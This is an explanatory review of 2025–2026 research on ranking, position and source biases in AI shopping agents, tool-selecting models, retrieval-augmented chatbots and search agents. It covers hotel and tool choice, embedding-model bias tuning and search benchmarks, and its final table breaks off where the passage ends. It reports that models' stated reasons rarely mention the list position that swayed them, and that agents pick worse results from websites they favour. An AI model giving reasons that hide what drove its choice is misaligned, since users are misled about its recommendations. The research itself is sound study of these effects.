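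*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions run with five language models, at different levels of reasoning effort, with field data on human shoppers. The agents had to open listings to inspect them, as people do. They searched more widely than people and, like people, were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, though rank affected them less. They were least likely to open listings in the middle of the list, whereas people lose interest towards the bottom.

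Position affected the agents' final choices mainly when reasoning effort was low. Higher effort reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that had one. Wadi and Ma suggest that once an agent does the searching, what a listing displays may matter more than its position.

The two sets of results are compatible if the strong preferences in ACES come from models answering quickly. Low effort is also cheaper, so companies have a reason to use it for routine purchases. A router that sends shopping requests to a fast setting would then strengthen the influence of the shop's ranker, and testing the router or the ranker alone would miss this interaction.

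### The price of first place

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, asked twelve models to recommend one of five invented hotels. They randomised each hotel's price, rating, reviews and other details, as well as its place in the list, and gave each model 3,024 of these choices. Averaged over all models, a hotel in second place was 2.1 percentage points less likely to be recommended than one in first place, and a hotel in fifth place was 3.7 points less likely. That works out to about 22% for the first hotel and 19% for the last.

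By comparison, raising the guest rating from 3.9 to 4.7 added 31.6 points, and raising the price from $129 to $249 a night subtracted 30.0. Each extra dollar therefore lowered the result by about a quarter of a point, which makes the average advantage of first place equivalent to a price cut of $11.70 a night.

The pooled figure describes hardly any of the models well. Most were nearly neutral about position, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points. If each model counts equally, it accounts for roughly three-quarters of the pooled effect, and the other eleven average less than 1 point. List order would matter little to a traveller using one of those eleven, but one using Gemini 2.0 Flash would get the first hotel about 40% of the time, regardless of which hotel it was.

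The models also had to give reasons for their choices, and at most 0.7% of the reasons mentioned position. The reasons reflected the influence of price and rating fairly well, so a user would find them plausible but learn nothing from them about the effect of the ranking.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) studied how sellers' claims influence AI shoppers and also measured the effect of product order. They showed a model two products with the same rating and specifications, added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one, and raised that product's price in steps of up to 26%. Each product appeared first in half the trials, so the model would choose the first option 50% of the time if order had no effect. GPT-4o chose it in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the added sentence had little influence.

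The 65% figure understates the effect of position on choices between otherwise equal products, because one product cost more in most of these trials and GPT-4o nearly always avoids the more expensive of two identical products. When the products had the same price and no added sentence, every model chose the first one almost every time. The discount needed to offset first place was at most 3.2% in the models most sensitive to price, 14% in GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% in two small models, Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B.

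Differences in the products probably explain much of the gap between the 3.2% premium and the result in ACES, where placement in the top row could offset a doubling of the price. When two pairs of headphones are identical, the more expensive pair is plainly the worse buy. The ACES products differed in brand, picture and features, so an agent could always find some merit in a more expensive one. Most real shopping lists are more like those in ACES.

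When an agent takes the first of two equally good products, the customer loses nothing, but the seller in second place loses the sale. If all agents break ties the same way, that seller loses nearly all such sales. The platform sets the order and may sell the top place, which gives it a power over sellers that customers have no reason to notice. Customers also lose when the first product is somewhat worse and the agent still takes it.

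### Tools that do the same job

Online marketplaces offer agents many interchangeable tools. Typically, a retriever finds a few that suit the request and puts their names and descriptions in the model's prompt. The model then calls one. The choice determines which company gets paid, whose code runs and who receives the user's data.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, assembled ten groups of five tools that perform the same function, such as weather forecasting or translation, and wrote 100 requests for each group. They ran every request five times and rotated the list so that each tool came first once. To measure bias, they compared each tool's share of the calls with an equal share:

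bias = ½ × (|P₁ − 1/5| + … + |P₅ − 1/5|)

The result is the fraction of calls that would have to move to another tool to make the shares equal, and it ranges from 0 to 0.8. The researchers applied the same formula to positions in the list, and rotating the tools let them measure the two biases separately. A model that always calls the same tool scores 0.8 for tool bias and 0 for position bias, because that tool appears equally often in each position. A model that always calls the first tool listed scores 0 for tool bias and 0.8 for position bias.

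| Model | Tool bias | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Position mattered most in the groups where a model had no clear favourite. Shuffling the list before each request would spread the effect of position evenly across the providers, but it would not change tool bias.

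The models saw only each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. They had no information about speed or reliability, which could justify choosing one weather service more often than another. The best predictor of their choices was how closely a description resembled the request. When the researchers swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in each group, about a third of Gemini's calls moved to a different tool. Further training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on text full of one tool's details raised that tool's share from 0.6% to 12.8%, so a provider could also gain from appearing often in training data.

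The remedy Blankenstein and colleagues propose adds another component that doesn't make the final choice. A smaller model picks out the tools that can do the job, and the software then chooses one of them at random, which removes the advantage of being listed first. The smaller model almost never let in an unsuitable tool, but it left out 11% of the suitable ones, which then had no chance of being chosen.

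### When the task overrides position

In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in August and September 2026, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect AI applications to tools. The researchers gave the models tools that differed in only one respect and balanced the tools' positions.

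In one test, the models chose between two order-placing tools that differed only in the tool's name or the name of the server providing it. All five models picked the first-listed tool in 92–100% of trials. Differences in the tools' inputs influenced the choice much more than differences in names. In 97% of trials, GPT-5.4 mini chose a tool with a separate field for each detail over one that bundled the details, and it picked the first-listed tool in only 51%.

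Small changes of wording could greatly affect how often models chose a tool. Renaming an email tool's "to" field "recipient_id" cut the tool's share of selections to 1–10%, while renaming the field "receiver" left the share at 35–51%. The models presumably took "recipient_id" to mean an account number instead of an email address.

Li and colleagues also gave one of two email tools an extra field for sending someone a copy. When the request didn't mention a copy, the five models chose the first-listed tool in 81–100% of trials. When it did, they chose the tool with the extra field every time, even if it was listed second. A real requirement can thus override a strong position effect. But when that tool's "to" field was also renamed "recipient_id", three of the models chose it in only 53–67% of trials. In the rest, they chose the other tool, which couldn't send the requested copy.

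These results suggest that a ranker influences an agent most when the options are interchangeable, and that this influence shrinks quickly when the request gives the agent a reason to prefer one. Order can also change models' factual answers, even when only one is right.

### Preferences that a perfect ranker would leave in place

Some bias comes from the agent making the choice, regardless of the order in which items are listed. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how an item's source website affects an agent's choice. Twelve models handled 4,822 requests for products, places to stay and academic papers by searching the web and selecting from up to ten results at a time. A separate language model, which could not see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met.

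The researchers showed each list in every rotation, so each result appeared once in each position. They then compared results from different websites that met the same requirements, each at the same position. To account for some websites competing mostly against strong rivals and others against weak ones, they combined the comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model, which rates competitors from the outcomes of their matches.

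All twelve models favoured some websites and avoided others, and their preferences were largely the same. All of them preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target. Ten preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia. In the Qwen and Llama families, the newer models had stronger preferences than the older ones, so this bias may not fade as models improve.

To test whether the preference could outweigh merit, Song and colleagues paired results in which one met all the requirements that the other met, plus one more. They counted only the cases in which the agent selected exactly one of the two. The agent chose the worse result 68% of the time (the median across models and domains) when it came from a preferred website and the better one came from an avoided website. This fell to 2% when the websites were swapped, and was 19% when the model neither favoured nor avoided either website.

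Ranking every list perfectly by merit would not solve this, because the agents passed over better items even when position was held equal. A ranker could compensate by moving up the websites an agent avoids, but it would then be ranking by the agent's biases and would need adjusting for every model.

The preference might be partly reasonable. The judge saw only each result's title and a short extract, and an agent may infer something about refunds or reliability from a website's name that the extract leaves out. Agents relied less on the source when the researchers supplied missing information, which fits that explanation. But if a user asks for a hotel with parking and breakfast, and the agent picks one without parking because it distrusts the other website, the user would not usually consider that a good choice.

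Song and colleagues swapped the website names on otherwise identical items. In every model and domain, agents selected the same content more often under the name of a website they preferred than under the name of one they avoided. When the researchers trained agents on pairs of items in which one website more often supplied the better item, the agents learned to favour that website. Balancing the pairs weakened an existing preference.

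Hiding website names from the agent also weakened the preference. A retriever or ranker could therefore reduce the preference by removing the names before passing on the results, even though the preference arises in the agent. But the agent then couldn't consider the source when the user has a good reason to care about it.

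## The embedding model in question-answering systems

Researchers have deliberately biased the embedding models that select a chatbot's documents, to measure how much of the bias reaches its answers.

### From question to answer

Engineers call the design of the tenant's chatbot, which retrieves documents before it answers, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The retriever scores each document by the cosine of the angle between its vector d (the embedding model's list of numbers) and the question's vector q:

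similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The language model then answers from the k documents with the highest scores, where k is between one and ten in the experiments below.

A small difference in similarity can greatly change what the language model reads, because the retriever keeps only the top-ranked pages. For example, if a user asks for the name of a famous singer, pages about Whitney Houston and Michael Jackson would serve equally well. But if the embedding model places such questions slightly closer to pages about men, a page about a man will rank first almost every time.

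### Bias in each component

*Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer et al., 2025) used questions with more than one acceptable answer, so that a system could be biased without being wrong. In the gender task, the system had to name one public figure for each of 145 test questions, such as an athlete who had broken several records. In the political task, 200 test questions each offered a liberal and a conservative answer.

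One formula measured the bias of every component:

bias = share of items favouring group 1 − share favouring group 2

Group 1 was women or conservative views, and group 2 was men or liberal views, so a score of −1 means that every item concerned men or took a liberal view. The corpus score covers all the documents in the collection. The embedding model's score covers the top documents for each question, so it includes any bias in the corpus. The language model's score covers its answers without a document, and the whole system's score covers its answers with the top document. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, did most of the labelling. Its labels for political leaning matched those of human annotators 60% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (64%).

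Kim and colleagues combined a small embedding model, GTE-base, with six language models: three sizes of Llama 3.1, two of Gemma 2, and Mistral 7B. In the gender task, the embedding model scored −0.25 and the language models between −0.51 and −0.67, so all of them favoured men. Llama 8B scored −0.52 alone and −0.62 with retrieval, so the combined system was more biased than either part. In the political task, the embedding model scored −0.43. Retrieval moved Llama 8B closer to neutral, from −0.85 to −0.50, but moved Gemma 9B further away, from −0.14 to −0.25. The researchers call this interplay "bias conflict". They could not predict from the scores of the parts whether the whole system would be more or less biased.

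They then changed the embedding model's bias through further training, which pulled questions closer to documents about women or with conservative views and pushed them away from documents about men or with liberal views. They varied the method, speed and length of training to produce 60 embedding models for each task, 120 in all. They chose 20 per task that covered the full range of bias and paired each with all six language models, which gave 240 systems.

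### The linear relation

With the language model and corpus fixed, the system's bias rose in a nearly straight line with the embedding model's bias:

R = s·E + b

R is the system's bias, and E is the embedding model's bias. The sensitivity s is how much R changes when E changes. The remainder b combines the language model's own bias with anything else that changes when it receives a document.

In a hypothetical system with s = 0.6 and b = 0.2 in the political task, a neutral retriever (E = 0) would leave the output biased, with R = 0.2, or 60% conservative answers and 40% liberal ones. Unbiased output would require E = −0.2 / 0.6, or about −0.33, which means that a liberal document comes first for about two-thirds of the questions. If s were only 0.1, E would have to be −2, which is impossible because the scale ends at −1. Kim and colleagues found this problem in Qwen 2 7B, whose political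 bias was too strong and sensitivity too low for any embedding model to offset the bias.

The table shows the political results for five of the models. The last column gives a rough estimate of s, taken from a straight line through the result with the original embedding model and the point where the system becomes neutral.

| Language model | Bias alone | Bias with original retriever | E needed for neutral output | Approximate s |
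|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| Llama 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| Llama 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.1 |

Llama 405B's results show why b has to be measured in the complete system. On its own, the model strongly favoured liberal answers, yet an almost neutral retriever was enough to make its output neutral. The prompt probably explains much of this. When the researchers supplied a document, they also told the model to choose the best answer based on it. The gender prompt contained no such instruction, and Llama 405B needed an embedding model with a clear bias towards women (E = 0.32) to produce neutral output on that task.

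Tuning did little harm to retrieval in general. On a standard measure of whether the top result is relevant, the original embedding model scored 0.526. The versions that made each system neutral scored 0.519 to 0.528 for gender and 0.481 to 0.526 for politics. Choosing at random among the top eight documents, a common way to make rankings fairer, barely changed the bias, because most of those documents also concerned men or took liberal views.

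### Several documents and their order

Most real systems pass on more than one document. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave each place in the list its own weight:

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + b

E₁ is the average bias of the documents ranked first, and w₁ is the language model's sensitivity to that position. In an invented example with two documents, let w₁ = 0.4, w₂ = 0.2 and b = −0.2. A conservative document followed by a liberal one gives 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, which means the system is balanced. Reversing the order gives −0.4 + 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4, which means 70% of its answers are liberal.

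To estimate the weights, the researchers kept the two groups' documents in separate pools and set the probability of drawing from each pool at each place. They tested 36 combinations of bias levels for two documents, 64 for three and 243 for five, with four language models. They fitted the equation to four-fifths of the combinations and used it to predict the rest.

The paper reports that the equation predicted the bias of unseen combinations in 17 of 24 settings. It explained 90–99% of the variation for politics. For gender, it explained about 99% with two documents, but only 40% for Gemma with five. Llama relied most on the first documents in both tasks, while Qwen relied more on later ones for gender. With five documents, some gender weights were negative, so a document about a woman in one of those positions made the model slightly less likely to choose a woman. The equation assumes that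 documents act independently, but the negative weights suggest they sometimes interfere with one another.

The same experiments show how much bias retrieval can introduce. Without documents, Llama 8B was nearly neutral in the gender task (−0.07). With one document, it scored −0.80, the same as the retriever. The knowledge base also favoured men, but less strongly (−0.49). In the political task, where the knowledge base was balanced and the retriever nearly so, adding one document moved Llama 8B from −0.72 to −0.30.

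Zhao and colleagues also used the equation to correct the bias by reranking, without retraining the embedding model. For each question, they took the 20 most relevant documents, then selected and ordered a few of them, balancing relevance against the predicted bias of the whole set of answers. They aimed for a bias between −0.1 and 0.1, and the measured bias fell in that range in 8 of 12 political settings and 9 of 12 gender settings. For Llama with five documents, political bias went from −0.25 to 0.04 with almost no loss of relevance. Correcting gender bias reduced relevance more because there were fewer suitable documents about women.

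The method failed for Gemma in the political task. The equation predicted that the most relevant documents would already meet the target, so the reranker kept them or ones very close to them, and the measured bias stayed between −0.13 and −0.16. Gemma also refused many questions, which complicates its scores because a refusal counts as zero bias, and a system that refused every question would therefore score as unbiased.

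### When documents add stereotypes

A system can also show bias by relying on stereotypes when it lacks evidence. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2026) report that language models often amplify biases in retrieved documents, whether in English, Chinese or Japanese. In one of their test questions, a man and a woman were late for a board meeting, and the model must say who the secretary was. Without more information, the right answer is "unknown". The bias score is the percentage of answers that follow the stereotype minus the percentage that go against it.

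On the English gender questions, all 16 models gave more stereotyped answers when the retriever could draw only on stereotyped sentences. GPT-3.5's score rose from 5.2 to 14.5, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's from −0.5 to 12.2, and that of the reasoning model o4-mini from 2.1 to 9.7. The effect was generally smaller when the question contained enough information to settle the answer.

"Amplify" is a little misleading here because the comparison is with each model's answers without retrieval. The results show that stereotyped documents add to a model's own bias, not that the answers are more biased than the documents. Every sentence in the stereotyped collection expressed a stereotype, yet GPT-3.5 scored only 10 points higher with it than with a collection of opposite sentences.

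The share of biased documents also doesn't explain the whole effect. When Zhang and colleagues used a mixed collection, a keyword-based retriever returned the fewest stereotyped sentences (46%), but GPT-3.5 scored highest with it (17.4). Contriever, an embedding-based retriever, returned more (59%), and GPT-3.5 scored 9.8. Two retrievers with the same E could therefore have different effects, depending on which biased documents they return.

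Retrieving ordinary documents can reduce a model's stereotyping. In *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, Parihar and Cheng (2026) gave Llama 3 8B passages from Wikipedia or the web, and its overall bias score on three stereotype tests fell from 2.72 to about 2.3. But when they also asked the model to reason step by step, the score rose to 3.4 or 3.5. Reasoning without retrieval hardly changed the original score (2.77). Parihar and Cheng ran each experiment only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

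The most consistent remedy that Zhang and colleagues tried was to have another model summarise the documents neutrally first, which brought the scores of all four models they tested closer to zero. A two-stage prompt that told models to ignore stereotypes reduced GPT-3.5's score from 14.5 to 0 but raised Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's from 4.6 to 16.8.

### Which groups gain from retrieval

Retrieval can also be unfair by helping with some subjects more than others. In *Who Benefits from RAG?*, Dehghan and McDonald (2026) had two language models write short Wikipedia articles from titles, and titles from articles. They scored the results from 0 to 100 by how closely the wording matched the original, and compared the scores across groups of subjects, for instance grouped by popularity.

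Retrieval raised average scores, but the gains were uneven. In the most extreme comparison, one popularity group gained 36.7 points more than another. When Gemma wrote articles about geography, the gap between the best- and worst-served popularity groups was 8.3 points without retrieval, 16.8 with Contriever and 20.8 with keyword search. Retrieval sometimes narrowed the gap. In one set of titles for military history, the gap fell from 10.8 points to 1.6.

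To look for the cause, Dehghan and McDonald measured how many of a group's documents the retriever returned, how much those documents improved the answers, and how often the language model used them. Groups that did well on these measures often had more accurate answers, but in some comparisons they had less accurate ones. Each correlation rests on only four groups, so it is weak evidence about causes. Some of the gaps may also be due to chance, since gaps appeared even when the researchers grouped subjects by initial letter.

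### Rewriting the question

Many systems have a language model rewrite the user's question before the search. This remedy is easy to try because it changes neither the embedding model nor the documents. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewriting reduces four preferences unrelated to a document's content. Retrievers tend to favour documents that are short, repeat the question's exact words, mention the subject often or give the answer near the beginning.

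The researchers compared pairs of documents that contained the same answer but differed in one of these features. With the original questions, 21 of 24 combinations of retriever and feature showed a statistically significant preference. After simple rewriting, 13 did, and the average t-statistic, which measures how clearly a preference stands out from random variation, fell by 54%.

Much of that improvement may be illusory. The t-statistic divides the average preference by a measure of how much it varies:

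t = average difference in score / (standard deviation / √n)

In an invented example with 200 pairs, an average difference of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.08 give a t-statistic of 8.8. If rewriting doubles the standard deviation, the t-statistic falls to 4.4, even though the retriever's average preference is the same. Goyal and colleagues think something like this happened, because after rewriting, the scores depended more on repetition and where the answer appeared.

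A harder test supports their view. It paired a document that had all four attractive features but no answer with one that contained the answer among unrelated text. Three retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher at most 2.0% of the time with the original questions, and at most 3.6% with rewritten ones. Searching with a made-up answer instead of the question worked better, but even the best retriever then succeeded only 20% of the time. The study did not examine the final answers, so it does not show how much a language model would correct this bias or make it worse.

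### Other topics and other models

Offsetting one bias with another might work only for the topics and models tested. Kim and colleagues' political results suggest that the concern about models is justified. If a company tuned its embedding model to 0.53, the right value for Mistral, and later switched to Llama 405B, with s at about 1, the system's bias would be roughly 0.53 − 0.04 = 0.49, which is about as conservative as the original system was liberal.

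*Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Park, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested a system on questions for which a man and a woman were both correct answers. The system could choose either person or reply "both". It favoured men in four of the nine topics and women in five. These disparities almost cancelled out, averaging −0.0004, although the typical topic had a disparity of nearly 2 percentage points.

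Applying the same correction to every topic made some disparities worse. Most topics needed a push towards men, but when the researchers pushed every topic that way, the disparity in favour of men for actors and filmmakers grew from 2.1 to 5.0 points. They had more success tuning the reranker separately for each topic. To build the training data, they gave the language model one document at a time and recorded which person it chose. They then trained the reranker to favour documents that led the model to choose the disadvantaged group's candidate. This cut the average size of the disparities by 51%, and by 40% on a second dataset, without reducing accuracy. Tuning the retriever, using an approach like Kim and colleagues', cut the average by only 4% with one correction for all topics and by 30% with a separate correction for each.

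Some corrections carry over to new settings. Kim and colleagues found similar linear relationships with a second embedding model and with other document collections, and a neutral system stayed neutral after small changes to the corpus. The position weights that Zhao and colleagues estimated also reduced political bias on a different set of questions. But most of these tests used small open models or models that are now old, and none shows that the same values would suit current models.

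A system with a neutral retriever still keeps whatever bias b contains. An offset is better treated as a calibration that engineers need to repeat when they change the language model and check for each topic. It makes sense only for questions with several good answers, because balancing the groups on a question with one correct answer would introduce errors.

The answer format may affect bias as much as the retriever does. The disparities were a few percentage points when the system could reply "both", but bias scores often exceeded 0.5 when it had to give one name. The datasets also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but letting a system name several people may be simpler than tuning its embedding model.

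A chatbot's answer can also be balanced when its sources are not, because the language model's bias offsets the retriever's. If the chatbot links to those sources, a user who follows the links will see the retriever's bias without that offset.

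## Retrievers and result order in AI search agents

The question-answering systems above search once and then answer. A search agent writes its own queries and keeps searching until it decides it has enough evidence. It can make up for a weak retriever by searching again, but misleading early results can lead it to search for the wrong things later.

### The search loop

Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, describe the loop that these agents commonly follow. The agent sends a query to a search tool and gets back a few results, each with a short extract, or snippet. It then opens a document to read more, searches again with a new query, or stops and answers. It makes this choice at every turn, from a context that contains everything so far:

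Cₜ = [I, x, y₀, O₀, …, yₜ₋₁, Oₜ₋₁]

I stands for the instructions, x for the user's question, each y for something the model wrote, and each O for what the tools returned.

Because earlier results stay in the agent's context, the retriever influences the agent's next query as well as its evidence. If the first results all concern one suspect in an unsolved theft, the next query will probably contain that suspect's name. The retriever's component effect includes these indirect effects, so holding the decider fixed means keeping the model and instructions the same while letting its queries change.

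In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that search snippets filled 66–85% of six agents' contexts, while opened documents filled 2–16%. The search tool therefore selected most of the text these agents read.

The scaffold also determines how much of each document the agent sees. Vuong and colleagues built a search tool that finds 300 passages, reranks them and shows the agent only the best-matching fragment from each of the top ten or fewer. Each fragment is roughly a tenth of its passage, and the agent can then ask for the surrounding text. In tests with three models on three benchmarks, every model answered more questions correctly with this scaffold than with either of two others, without retraining.

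### Replacing the retriever

On the live web, researchers can't tell how much a retriever contributes, because pages change and search companies don't disclose how they rank them. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a fixed collection of documents for 830 questions from BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of hard-to-find facts. One question asks for the title of a publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, including one who was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another who holds a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making*, and confirming it requires reading several pages.

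To find those pages, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to search for supporting evidence. Student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking every clue and looking for missing pages. The final collection has 100,195 documents. On average, about six documents contain evidence for each question, and about three of those contain the answer.

Each search returned five documents, each cut to its first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers tested each model with two retrievers: BM25, a classic method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

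| Model | No search | BM25 | Embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b (high effort) | 3.1 | 28.7 | 42.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | 14.3 | 36.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1 | 15.5 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.4 |

The better retriever cut GPT-5's errors by about a third and more than doubled the scores of Sonnet 4, Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The weakest model, Qwen3-32B, gained only 7 points. It made fewer than one search per question on average, so a better retriever could make little difference.

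GPT-5 made up for much of BM25's weakness by searching about 23 times per question. When the researchers used the whole question as a single query, BM25 put only 1.2% of the evidence documents in its top five, while the embedding model put 14.5% there. Over all its searches, GPT-5 found 61.7% of the evidence with BM25 and 79.0% with the embedding model. The embedding model's advantage therefore fell from twelve times as much evidence on a single query to 1.3 times as much over all of GPT-5's searches. Documents missed in one search limit an agent that can search again much less than a system that searches only once.

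Finding the evidence was still the main difficulty. When the researchers put all the relevant documents into GPT-4.1's prompt, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 35.4% when it had to search with the better retriever. Part of that difference comes from the 512-token cut, which, for 13.5% of the questions, removed the answer from every document that contained it. Letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its score to 43.6%.

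### More searches and better rankings

Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard* collects later results, the newest from February 2026. Its preferred judge of answers is now Qwen3-32B instead of GPT-4.1, so its scores differ slightly from those above. In the newest paired comparisons, from December 2025, replacing BM25 with an embedding model, the same one in each case, raised scores by 13 to 17 points. GLM-4.7 rose from 33.3% to 50.2%, Tongyi DeepResearch from 36.9% to 51.9%, and gpt-oss-120b from 43.6% to 57.0%. The highest score on the leaderboard is 80.0%, for GPT-5 mini with the openJiuwen-deepsearch search system.

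In August 2025, gpt-oss-120b at high effort scored 29.2% with BM25 and 44.1% with the embedding model, making 18 or 19 searches per question. In the December runs, it made about 47 searches per question with BM25 and scored 43.6%, nearly matching the embedding model's earlier score. The extra searches may not explain all of the improvement, because the data don't show what else changed between the two sets of runs.

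Adding a reranker also helps. In *Rerank Before You Reason*, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin kept the same embedding model but had a reranker reorder its top 50 documents before the agent received five. At high effort, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy rose from 51.2% to 63.4%, and the number of searches fell from 26 to 23. With the reranker, it scored 58.0% at medium effort, higher than at high effort without the reranker. Spending computation on reranking therefore improved accuracy more than spending it on the agent's reasoning, though the researchers ran each setup only once.

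### Which agents find the evidence

Agents that share a retriever can still find different documents because they write different queries. Liu and colleagues ran six open-weight agents on BrowseComp-Plus with the same embedding model and tools. The agents found between 52.0% and 78.7% of the documents that contained the answers, and the agents that found more of these documents also answered more questions correctly.

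To see how much of the stronger agents' advantage went with finding these documents, Liu and colleagues fitted a regression to 4,919 runs. In simplified form, it is

correct = question term + agent term + γ × recall + other terms

The question term accounts for each question's difficulty, so the model compares agents only on the same question. The agent term measures each agent's advantage over gpt-oss-120b, the weakest of the six. Adding recall (the share of answer-bearing documents an agent retrieved) to the regression shrank the other agents' advantages by 56–60%. For example, if an agent had a 30-point advantage, 17 or 18 of those points would have been associated with retrieving more of the right documents.

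On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a document containing the answer and others didn't. The agents that did were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others.

This is an association, because nobody assigned documents to agents at random. A more capable model may both write better queries and reason better about the results, in which case part of the 56–60% is due to its reasoning. A model may also partly remember an answer and search for it by name, so that its memory leads it to the document. The low success rate without retrieval shows that the agents rarely answered from memory alone, but it doesn't rule out searches guided by partial memory. Randomly withholding the key documents from some runs would separate these explanations.

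All six agents used the same retriever, so the regression also can't measure the retriever's component effect. The differences in recall come from the deciders' queries. In one run, GLM 5.1 had to identify a state from clues about its capital, population growth and border with a region of a neighbouring country. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, interpreted the other clues to match, and gave a Himalayan bird as its answer. Kimi K2.6 checked one candidate after another with the same retriever and arrived at Idaho, whose state bird was the right answer.

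For five of the agents, between 52% and 64% of errors occurred when the agent had found no document containing the answer. For Kimi K2.6, slightly more than half occurred when it had found one. DeepSeek V4 Pro was almost exactly as accurate as Kimi K2.6, but most of its errors occurred when it had found no such document, so an engineer could not tell from their overall scores whether to work on the searching or the reading.

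Agents that searched more were not necessarily more accurate. GLM 5.1 answered 74.1% of the questions correctly with a median of 14 searches, while gpt-oss-120b answered 38.0% correctly with a median of 33. This is consistent with the leaderboard, where gpt-oss-120b did better when it searched more, because in comparisons between agents a long search is often a sign that the agent has failed to find anything.

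High recall isn't always necessary for high accuracy. In Tevatron's data, the top-scoring system reached 80.0% accuracy but retrieved only 54.5% of the evidence documents, while GPT-5 with the embedding model retrieved 79.0% and scored 71.7%. A specialised system may need fewer documents to reach an answer, or may record its retrievals differently.

### From accuracy to misalignment

A retriever that raises GPT-5's error rate from 30% to 44% adds to misalignment in the sense used here, because a wrong answer is a gap between what users want and what they get. But obscure factual questions with a single right answer measure only how often a system fails, not whether its failures favour a company, a party or a group, or how much harm they would do. Retuning can also change an embedding model's political leaning with little effect on how well it finds relevant documents, as the previous section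 showed, so a developer who chooses the most accurate retriever hasn't tested it for bias.

The models' confidence bears more directly on harm, because a user is less likely to act on a wrong answer if the model expresses doubt about it. Chen and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence and measured the calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Switching to the embedding model reduced this error from 13.5% to 9.1% for GPT-5 and from 22.0% to 12.8% for Opus 4, but raised it from 12.6% to 16.8% for o3. GPT-4.1's error fell from 69% to 55%, but it remained badly overconfident even with the better retriever.

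### Swapping two search results

Replacing a retriever changes which documents the agent receives. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, changed only the order of the documents. They used software to generate small worlds of fictional people and events, so that no model could know the answers from training. One question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003, and the right answer is Ines Ashdown. Of the 20 short documents in that world, three name her, two name Maren Morrow, and the other 15 are irrelevant.

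The agent's first search returns one document that supports Ashdown, one that supports Morrow and one that is irrelevant. The misleading document comes first in one condition, and the correct one comes first in the other. Ten models attempted 200 such questions in both conditions, and a separate model judged the answers. An answer counted as an error of this kind if it was incorrect and contained the wrong person's name. Declining to choose did not count.

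Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong name in 61 of 200 runs (30.5%) when the misleading document came first and in 9 of 200 (4.5%) when the correct one did. The effect of order is the difference, 26 percentage points. The table gives this effect for the nine models with reliable results. Its last two columns cover only the runs in which the misleading document came first, and show how often the agent gave the wrong name when it had opened the correct document and when it had not.

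| Model | Effect of order (points) | 95% interval | Wrong after opening the correct document | Wrong without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 | 58.1 to 72.4 | 66% of 181 | 100% of 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 | 37.7 to 52.3 | 69% of 193 | 29% of 7 |
| Qwen3-Next | +34.5 | 27.0 to 41.7 | 22% of 159 | 100% of 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +33.0 | 26.2 to 39.7 | 41% of 198 | 100% of 2 |
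| Claude Opus 5 | +26.0 | 19.8 to 32.5 | 0% of 58 | 43% of 142 |
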